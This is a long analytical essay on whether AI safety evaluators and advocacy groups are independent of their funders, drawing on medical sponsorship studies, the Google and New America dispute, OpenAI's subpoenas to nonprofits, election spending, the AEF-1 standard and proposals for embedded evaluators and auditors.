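Medicine has the longest record of measuring whether sponsors get the results they want. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

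The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the slant may have entered when researchers wrote up the results. The rest could come from choices these checks miss, such as testing a new drug against a weak alternative.

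The closest counterpart in AI is a developer's report on its own model. The next closest is an evaluation that a developer pays for, such as Apollo Research's. METR takes no fee, so the drug findings apply to it less directly. But a developer that sets the dates and questions of an investigation, as OpenAI did in August 2026, has some of the same power as a sponsor that designs a trial. The drug studies also suggest that a careful reader could find nothing wrong with any single evaluation and still miss a bias in the whole collection.

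### Google, New America and Open Markets

New America is a think tank in Washington that has long received money from Google. Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, was a founding member of New America's board and later its chairman. By 2017 he, his foundation and Google had given the think tank nearly $20 million (Cohen, 2018, *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*) or $21 million (The Intercept, 2017). New America housed Open Markets, a programme on corporate monopolies whose head, Barry Lynn, had been warning for years about concentration in technology and other industries.

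The dispute began in June 2016, when Open Markets held a conference where Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted tougher action against monopolies, gave a speech. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked Lynn why nobody had told Google about the event. Lynn replied that New America didn't normally warn companies about its work and that the conference was public. Slaughter wrote back that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and told him to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others".

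Warren had planned to give the speech at New America's annual conference in May, but Lynn had discouraged this because it might cause discomfort at a high level. So even the think tank's best-known critic of Google had moved a critical speech to a less prominent event, apparently without any request from Google.

A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the decision. According to The New York Times, Schmidt told Slaughter that he was displeased, and the statement disappeared from New America's website for a time. On 29 June 2017 Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. The two sides spent the next two months discussing how to make the programme a separate organisation. Lynn then took his story to the Times, which published it on 30 August, and New America dismissed him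 the same day.

Lynn said he lost his job because of Google's reaction to the statement. Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) reports an allegation that Schmidt had threatened to end the funding unless Lynn's team left. A Google spokesperson denied that Schmidt had threatened the funding or played any part in the decision, and said Google's support for 2017 was unchanged.

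Slaughter also denied that Google had lobbied for the expulsion. In a statement, New America (2017) pointed out that Open Markets had held the same views for more than ten years, so Google would already have known about them. It attributed the expulsion to Lynn's repeated refusal to follow its standards of openness and collegiality. This was a reasonable defence, though a limited one. New America had kept Open Markets for a year after the quarrel over the conference, and a think tank determined to please Google could have closed it much earlier.

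New America's board then hired a management consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with the organisation. Cohen reports that most of the employees he spoke to felt confident of its intellectual independence and didn't think Lynn had left because of donor pressure. However, the board had chosen the consultant, and people who still worked there had reasons to be careful. One told him that New America stifled internal critics and sometimes fired them.

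Other episodes make it more plausible that staff came under pressure. When a New America fellow was investigating a battery company, the company's chief executive rang Slaughter to discuss a possible donation and complain about the reporting. Slaughter passed the complaint to the fellow's editor, and later apologised. Another fellow, Franklin Foer, was about to publish a book on the dangers of large technology companies. He says he learned that New America's head of fundraising had worried about Google's reaction and had pressed colleagues at a meeting to play down the organisation's link with the book. New America replied that people at the meeting remembered it differently, and that the organisation had paid for the book and promoted it heavily.

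Slaughter's 2016 email is rare written proof that the head of a research organisation weighed a programme's work against a donor's likely reaction and told the programme's head to do the same. The case against New America therefore doesn't depend on whether Schmidt asked for anything, which nobody outside Google and New America can settle. The official reason for the separation also involves the donor. Slaughter complained that Lynn gave colleagues too little notice of work that affected their programmes, and one way it affected them was by upsetting a donor they shared.

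Corporations supplied only 12% of New America's revenue in 2016, up from 5% two years earlier. But the organisation had no endowment, had moved into much more expensive offices and was forecasting an $11 million fall in its net assets for 2017. When a chief executive expects a deficit, even a donor that provides a small share of the budget can matter a great deal.

New America now publishes the amount and purpose of each gift. It chose not to adopt a policy on whether staff should warn donors about critical work, so its researchers still have to guess whether they should. Lynn's team became the independent Open Markets Institute.

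### The charge against effective altruism

In November 2026 several writers argued that effective altruism connects AI's funders, developers and evaluators so closely that the evaluators can't be independent. Bak-Coleman made the most detailed case, in a personal blog post aimed at the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations. The forum had published an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies, and had asked the companies in it to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman replied by mapping the links between companies, charities and evaluators, with a lot of help from AI, and asked readers to report mistakes.

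Bak-Coleman describes a general pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. The main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an organisation in the forum. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre with effective altruist funding, and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

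Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that has also published Dan Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians at AI companies. A few days later, the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which made the related complaint that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members.

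Bak-Coleman expected to hear that some donors had moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees had sold theirs or changed their minds. Some of those criticised had already taken similar steps. Coefficient Giving, for example, has a policy of giving away its AI profits, and METR bans gifts from developers' staff. Bak-Coleman thinks such answers don't address the objection, which is to the structure, regardless of what any individual has done.

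However, a map of ties between organisations is weak evidence of influence because it doesn't show which way the influence runs. A former OpenAI adviser might go easy on old colleagues, or might have left because of what those colleagues were doing. Evaluators with other backgrounds may have such ties too. For example, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Bak-Coleman names as an exception to the effective altruist pattern, received money from the Facebook settlement.

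The criticism also combines two effects that could push in opposite directions. People with a financial interest in AI companies have a reason to play down the risks. People who share effective altruism's outlook are inclined to take catastrophic risks very seriously, and might exaggerate them. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration accuses the movement of such exaggeration, attacking it for promoting "doom".

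A shared outlook may show most clearly in which subjects organisations choose to study. Someone who thinks loss of control is the greatest danger will test for that before testing for discrimination in hiring, even if developers have no preference. Refusing developers' money or selling shares would not change this, but more varied funders and staff might.

### Published criticism and inside knowledge

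Organisations that depend on a company for money or access do publish criticism of it, so the capture argument is wrong if it means that they stay silent. METR has faulted Anthropic's risk reports several times, including after it got access to the company's offices. Open Markets criticised Google while it was part of a think tank that Google funded.

These examples don't rule out a subtler form of capture. An evaluator needs a reputation for independence, so it has a reason to publish some criticism even if it holds back the most damaging points. Open Markets' long run at New America looked like good evidence of tolerance for criticism until the two split in 2017.

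Silence is just as ambiguous, because a group that reports nothing wrong with a model may be afraid of the developer, or the model may be fine. If critics dismiss harsh reports as being for show and treat mild ones as proof of capture, no report could count against their view. Defenders make a similar mistake when they cite every harsh report as proof of independence.

Closeness to companies also has benefits that a count of ties leaves out. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* explains that many researchers feel they have to work in industry because training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders couldn't examine the inner workings of the best models. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said academic computer science wasn't set up to support work on that scale. Evaluators gain some experience of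 such work by hiring people who used to work at developers. Abdalla and Abdalla partly agree with the case for closeness. They say critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open their systems, so academics who want to do good must expose themselves to conflicts of interest. They would prefer a law that forces companies to give unaffiliated researchers access.

### A comparison that could settle it

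A fair test would compare what a group publishes with what it would have published without its ties to industry. Nobody can observe that alternative, but a change in funding unrelated to the group's work allows a close approximation.

One such change is due in spring 2027, when many of Anthropic's employees will be free to give away more of their shares. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator averages six serious criticisms per report on both Anthropic and OpenAI. After large gifts from Anthropic's staff, its average falls to four for Anthropic but stays at six for OpenAI. If evaluators that received no such gifts still average six for both companies, the gifts may have influenced the evaluator. If their average for Anthropic also falls to four, the company has probably improved.

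There are few reports to study. Suppose funding made as much difference in AI as in the drug studies, and 64% of reports by dependent groups were favourable, compared with 50% of the others. A study would need about 210 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. METR listed only 15 model evaluations in three and a half years. Even a bias as large as the one in medicine could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and it would be just as hard to show that no such bias existed.

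An experiment could get around the shortage of reports by having many reviewers grade the same one. Researchers could write a realistic safety report, put Anthropic's name on half the copies and OpenAI's on the rest, and hand them out at random to staff at evaluators with different sources of income. If people whose salaries depend partly on money from Anthropic's employees graded the report more kindly when it carried Anthropic's name, and other reviewers didn't, that would be strong evidence of bias. Participants would have to agree to some deception, and they might guess the purpose. The experiment also couldn't detect bias in which questions a group decides to ask. For that, researchers would need a dated record of the projects each group had considered and dropped, which they could compare with when it received gifts and signed access agreements.

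## Donor disclosure and the dispute over who backs AI advocacy

Each side in the fight over AI regulation accuses the other of hiding its funders. In 2025 OpenAI suspected its nonprofit critics of working with Elon Musk. In 2026 conservative writers accused some of the same groups of serving Anthropic or the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Donor lists would settle part of both disputes, but US law lets most of these groups keep them private.

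### Why the law protects donors

Legislators and voters have good reason to want donors' names. If one company funds all five groups that support a bill, the public may mistake one opinion for five independent ones.

Donors have good reason to want privacy if they could suffer for what they support. The leading case is NAACP v. Alabama. In 1956 Alabama tried to stop the civil rights organisation from working in the state, and a state court ordered it to hand over its members' names. The NAACP refused. It had evidence that members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that forcing the NAACP to give up the list would violate its members' freedom of association.

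Despite this protection, the government may demand donors' names if it has an important enough reason and asks for no more than it needs. California's rule failed that test in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). It required every charity that raised money in the state to report its major donors to officials, who rarely used the lists to investigate fraud. Donors who fund election spending get less protection. Citizens United, the 2010 decision that let companies spend without limit on elections, also upheld rules that make political spenders name their donors.

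How much the public can learn about a group's donors depends on the type of group. Most charities, advocacy groups and trade associations can keep their donors' names private. A super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, must regularly report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. But if a donor gives to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, which passes the money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the group's name. According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to reveal even its total income and spending until it files its annual return, which may be after the election.

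### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it over its change from a nonprofit into a business. He also tried to buy it in February 2025 and reportedly sought help from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In defending the lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to nonprofits that had criticised it.

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counts at least seven such organisations: the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Encode and the Midas Project. Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California law that makes developers of the most capable models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Midas Project, a watchdog, had one employee,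 its founder Tyler Johnston.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly posted the text of the demand to Encode in the company's defence. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reprints its nine requests. Five concerned Musk's links with Encode, its founding, its money or its campaigns, and one concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader, covering the name of every donor, with amounts and dates, every document about OpenAI's own governance, and every document about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating when the subpoena arrived in August.

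Other groups received similar demands. OpenAI asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources and everything it had on the restructuring. In Johnston's view, this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047 and a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

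Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and, according to Kwon, had not fully disclosed its funding. The others had opposed the restructuring and might in theory have had Musk's backing. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to learn whether the groups' funders held shares in its rivals. Kwon also said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request.

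The request about Musk's donations was reasonable. OpenAI had filed its own claims accusing Musk of harassing it, so proof that he was paying its critics would have been relevant. Even thezvi, who condemned most of the requests, didn't object to this one.

The evidence of a link was poor, however. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk didn't fund the group and had never spoken to it. Johnston pointed out that the Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, and said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk. OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. OpenAI had more reason to ask about the Future of Life Institute, whose main early donor was Musk, although his gift was already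 public.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and then alongside several of the groups, noted that Encode's brief already included information about its funding. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology hadn't filed briefs in the case. Page thought the real common factor was that the groups had campaigned against the restructuring.

The principle of the Alabama case, which involved a state's demand, can still apply to a company's subpoena because the company needs a court's power to enforce it. In Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a demand for a political campaign's internal messages. It ruled that where disclosure would discourage people from taking part, the side demanding the messages must show that they are highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and must keep the request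 narrow. A request for information about gifts from Musk could probably meet this standard, but a request for everything about SB 53 seems unlikely to.

Some of the people involved also risked reprisal. The Midas Project had helped to publish *The OpenAI Files*, a report that relied partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Full compliance would have given these sources' names to OpenAI, the organisation they had most reason to fear, whereas donor disclosure tells the public who pays for a campaign.

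The dispute burdened the groups even when they handed over nothing. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer refused, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

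Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI but thought the company could fight him with public information. Helen Toner, a former director, objected to "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in OpenAI's policy work (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

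No court seems to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. In August 2025 a judge said the court was reconsidering part of what it had let OpenAI investigate, after seeing how much the company was asking for. Encode formally refused to provide documents and heard nothing more. In October Kwon wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed, with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

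Later events partly favoured OpenAI. SB 53 became law at the end of September, but in October the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring with oversight conditions, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. Musk lost in May 2026, when a jury found after two hours that he had sued too late. The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Its role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). OpenAI still maintains that Musk and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign against it, but it has apparently published no evidence that he paid for any of the seven groups' work on the restructuring.

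### The accusation that safety groups serve Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made an early version of the opposite charge, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). On this view, a large developer talks up the dangers of AI to get rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks also complained of "propaganda money", which Fortune (2025) traced largely to effective altruist donors.

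The charge spread to nonprofits in September 2026, when several outlets published versions of it within about a week. Mizell (2026) focused on Moskovitz in the Fox News article *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. Crozier (2026) focused mainly on Anthropic's supporters in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

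Bass (2026) made the most complete argument in a post on X. Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, where, according to Bass, their value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Good Ventures funds most of the organisations that study or warn about AI, including METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalists who cover AI. Bass argues that these organisations would lose their funding if Anthropic failed, so none of them can judge the company independently, and that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

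Some of this is documented. Moskovitz and his wife moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit they haven't named. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, had financed a RAND programme that provided some of METR's money.

The claim about motive is an inference, and the remark about the payroll is wrong. METR takes no money from Anthropic, and its recent fundraising suggests it could survive losing the RAND money. If Coefficient's default policy of giving away its AI stakes covers the Anthropic shares, that would also weaken the link, because a rise in their price wouldn't pay for more reports about AI.

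Bass's point about volume is harder to dismiss. Even if everyone who warns about AI is sincere, the public will hear more warnings if their donors grow richer as Anthropic grows, whether or not the danger has increased. The same applies to the industry's own advocates, whose funders also grow richer as AI companies do.

Other versions of this criticism rely more on association. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticises METR because its chief executive has argued for open borders and because it works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government. Neither fact shows that METR favours Anthropic, and RAND's funding, if anything, points to the US government as a patron instead.

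The largest figures come from a Bull Moose Project report publicised by the New York Post. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that calls the Post's article deceptive, the report describes a network of donors around Coefficient that has spent $5.9 billion. The report also combines giving to candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations into one total of more than $611 million. The $5.9 billion probably includes gifts to unrelated causes, since AI safety is only one of many that Coefficient supports. The Post also quoted criticism of the safety groups from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, an advocacy group that does not disclose its own donors.

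Some of the groups have replied that they work with both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* notes that the Secure AI Project's leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient. The project answered that it supports both Republican and Democratic legislators. Readers can confirm Beckstead's former job, but they can't confirm who funds the project because it doesn't publicly disclose its donors.

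A better answer to the charge came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a past grantee of Open Philanthropy, signed a public statement against the company. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre attacked what it called a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself. An organisation that wanted to protect the value of Anthropic's shares would have been unlikely to sign such a statement that day. A critic could still point out that the centre's Dan Hendrycks advises xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, though in a small field where many people are connected, almost any statement can appear to favour someone.

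### Money in the 2026 elections

The developers and their leaders also spend openly on politics. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules on political money, counts over $180 million in donations to super PACs and advocacy groups before the 2026 midterm elections. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published by the Center, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors. The total is a good measure of the industry's political giving but a poor one of opposition to regulation, because it combines donors who want different laws.

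Leading the Future, the main super PAC against strict regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who lost his primary. It and its affiliates had over $20 million left (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Much of the original sum may have been pledges that were never paid.

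Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group is tied to three PACs, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one working with both. In June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had not donated again, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That leaves about $60 million from other donors, few of whom the public can identify.

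Public First Action may not use Anthropic's gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded that at least $5.5 million the group had passed to super PACs must therefore have come from donors it doesn't name. Anthropic's gift can still support election spending indirectly, because if it pays for the group's polling and events, the group can spend more of its other money on elections.

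Six people had given directly to the PACs, which had to name them. They included Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, who work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 and said he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. Gizmodo reports that Public First's founder had approached wealthy people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so staff of either company could be among the hidden donors. An OpenAI employee might reasonably want to hide such a gift from the company's president, who was funding the other side. Transformer's criticism is still fair, since the group lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer, so at least one outlet in the network Bass describes has criticised a safety group.

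Smaller safety-minded PACs joined in during the autumn. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations and spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, while Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending.

The industry's side also has hidden donors. Leading the Future names its own contributors, but it also funds Build American AI, which almost certainly has other donors. Innovation Council Action, set up to promote the Trump administration's AI policy, claimed to have $100 million and has not said who provided it. As of June 2026, Transformer could find no record that the group had spent anything on federal elections.

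People can put pressure on a named donor that they can't put on an anonymous one, as Brockman's case shows. He gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and OpenAI said it was staying out of the midterms. Because his support was public, OpenAI's staff could object to it, and he withdrew a planned $25 million.

### One test for every group

A reader can ask the same three questions about an advocacy group on any side. The answers below are based on public information, and those in the last column are judgements.

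| Group | Is the donor named? | Does the donor gain from the policy? | Would the group hold the view without the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Yes | Yes, AI investors and executives gain from lighter rules | Its donors' interests and its purpose are hard to separate |
| Build American AI | Only Leading the Future | Its known backers do | Unclear |
| Innovation Council Action | No | Unknown | Unclear |
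| Public First Action | Anthropic, but few others | Anthropic might gain or lose | Probably, but with far less to spend |
| Secure AI Project | No | Unknown | Unclear |
| Encode | In part | No gain shown | Probably |
| Midas Project | Not in full | No gain shown | Very probably, on less than $75,000 a year |
| METR | Mostly | Some funders have profited from Anthropic's growth | Probably |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes, mainly Vitalik Buterin | No obvious gain | Yes, it carried on after he objected |

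It can be hard to judge whether a donor gains, even when the donor is named. Anthropic would benefit from rules that its competitors found harder to follow, but strict rules could also delay its own models. Sacks's theory fits SB 53 poorly because the law targets developers of the most capable models, and few start-ups build those. The theory would fit better if Anthropic backed a costly licence for every company that sells AI.

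A record of defying its funders is the best evidence that a group's views are its own. The Future of Life Institute has such a record, as does the Center for AI Safety to a lesser extent. The election groups can hardly build one, because their donors give to advance a position that donor and group already share. Donors' names therefore matter most for these groups, but the public can't identify who gave most of Public First Action's money or any of Innovation Council Action's.

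## Rules that would let outsiders check independence

A reader of a safety report can't tell from a list of donors whether the developer chose the questions, rushed the work or removed the best evidence. Evaluators have written their own voluntary rules about these things, but only a few states have passed laws on them.

### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve member organisations Bak-Coleman criticised for their ties to industry, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard's first-named author, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance, and the other authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, so the people the standard governs largely wrote it.

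The evaluator must first have enough access and resources for a sound test. SecureBio meets this requirement by asking for a version of the model close to the public release and another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports disclose which versions it received and whether its access was too limited. AEF-1 requires the evaluator to tell readers what was missing, but it can't force a developer to provide it.

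The next requirements bar the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and require the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. For each evaluation, it must also disclose relevant conflicts, such as a competitor's shareholding in the evaluator or staff who also work for the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says people must stand aside if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company under evaluation. Developers may pay evaluators. SecureBio, for example, sometimes charges developers for its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result.

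The evaluator must also control its methods, analysis and conclusions. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can flag confidential business information. It will remove protected intellectual property and material that could help someone make a biological weapon, but developers can't use redaction to hide a bad result. It tells readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions. If the developer can fairly call most of the evidence confidential, an evaluation could meet all these conditions and still show readers little of that evidence, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic did.

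SecureBio has adopted the whole AEF-1 standard. METR included a completed AEF-1 checklist in its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce used the standard for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health. Staff from all three organisations helped write the standard. Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, and no outside body seems to check their answers.

Bak-Coleman found several gaps in the checklist besides the omission of recent jobs and job offers. It has no question about past consulting, for example. One researcher advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote the Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. The ban on control by the developer doesn't cover its competitors, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The standard also doesn't address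 donors' undisclosed shares in AI companies or an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should cover some of these cases, so a conscientious evaluator would mention them anyway. Lack of space doesn't explain the gaps, since AEF-1 runs to around 19 pages, while Bak-Coleman points out that medical journal editors fit their policy on about one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

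In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "embedded" evaluators lasting access like that of employees. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also called for embedding outside evaluators.

The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the safety side and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who could expect to do some of the evaluation work, have also signed.

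The signatories set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own or govern them, give them other significant business or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak freely to the company's board. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
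- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators, who need funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to customers' private data.

These conditions go further than AEF-1, especially on retaliation, but the signatories don't explain who would provide the secure funding. The limit on other business could exclude some likely candidates. Anthropic is using Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio, and a large firm is more likely than a small nonprofit to have other dealings with a developer.

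OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Nobody could hold OpenAI to that promise, because it was only a public statement.

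### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedding borrows from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work full-time at each American nuclear power plant. Amodei compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Both comparisons fit the daily work fairly well. For example, federal rules require nuclear plants to give resident inspectors an office and the same access as regular employees.

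The main difference is that the inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, so a plant's owner can't remove them or replace them with a friendlier team. The agency can also fine the owner or order the plant to shut down. METR has no such power at Anthropic, and SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR does have. An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the board and, within the limits of its agreement, the public, but can do little else if the company carries on anyway.

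Nuclear inspectors can also compare what they see with a licence and detailed technical rules. AI companies seldom make claims precise enough for anyone to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to prove them wrong. This would make clear what an evaluator had checked, but it wouldn't supply the settled methods that Cotra finds missing.

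Legal power doesn't guarantee a good inspection. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years without the resident inspectors catching it.

### Two plans for a system of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a plan for auditing whole companies instead of single models. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit set up to promote such audits, and its dozens of co-authors include staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo.

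The plan has four "assurance levels", which indicate how much an audit relied on the company's word. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all frontier model developers. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do audits at the top two levels. Such a label would have helped readers compare METR's projects in 2026.

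Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms and compulsory disclosure of financial ties, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving from a developer to an auditor, or the reverse, would have to wait for a set period. That rule would have applied to the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing it. The proposal also includes one body to accredit auditors and another to oversee them.

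Some established rules would be hard to apply to AI. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years in a row. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and only about seven companies build the most capable models. A specialist auditor would have to win nearly all of them as clients or earn much of its income elsewhere.

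The November paper by Kalkar and colleagues, on "independent verification organisations" (the term American legislators now use for licensed evaluators), proposes stronger rules on access. Evaluation would be compulsory for risky uses of AI, whether by the developer or by a company that adopts its model. The evaluator would first write a plan listing its questions and the evidence it needs, and an oversight body would judge whether the requests were proportionate. The company could object and propose alternatives, but an arbitrator would make the final decision. Under these rules, OpenAI could not have set the dates of METR's August investigation by itself.

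If the company still didn't provide the evidence, the evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. At present, when a company withholds records, the evaluator may be left with a vague report that few people read closely. Insurers, customers and regulators could act on a formal finding more easily. But it would discourage secrecy only if one of them did act, because Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to supply evidence and leave the decisions to others. If a regulator let companies release models after such a finding, they would still benefit from withholding records.

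Kalkar and colleagues also object that most current proposals focus on catastrophic risk and neglect more common harms, such as those from AI that screens job applicants. The complaint is reasonable, though two of the four authors run a project that tests AI in everyday use and might benefit if the proposals were broadened.

### Who can reward or punish the evaluator

Neither plan will work unless someone pays for it, and each way of paying gives somebody influence over the evaluator.

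| Who pays | Who can reward the evaluator | Who can punish it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, for each evaluation | The developer, by hiring it again | The developer, by hiring a competitor | Credit rating agencies |
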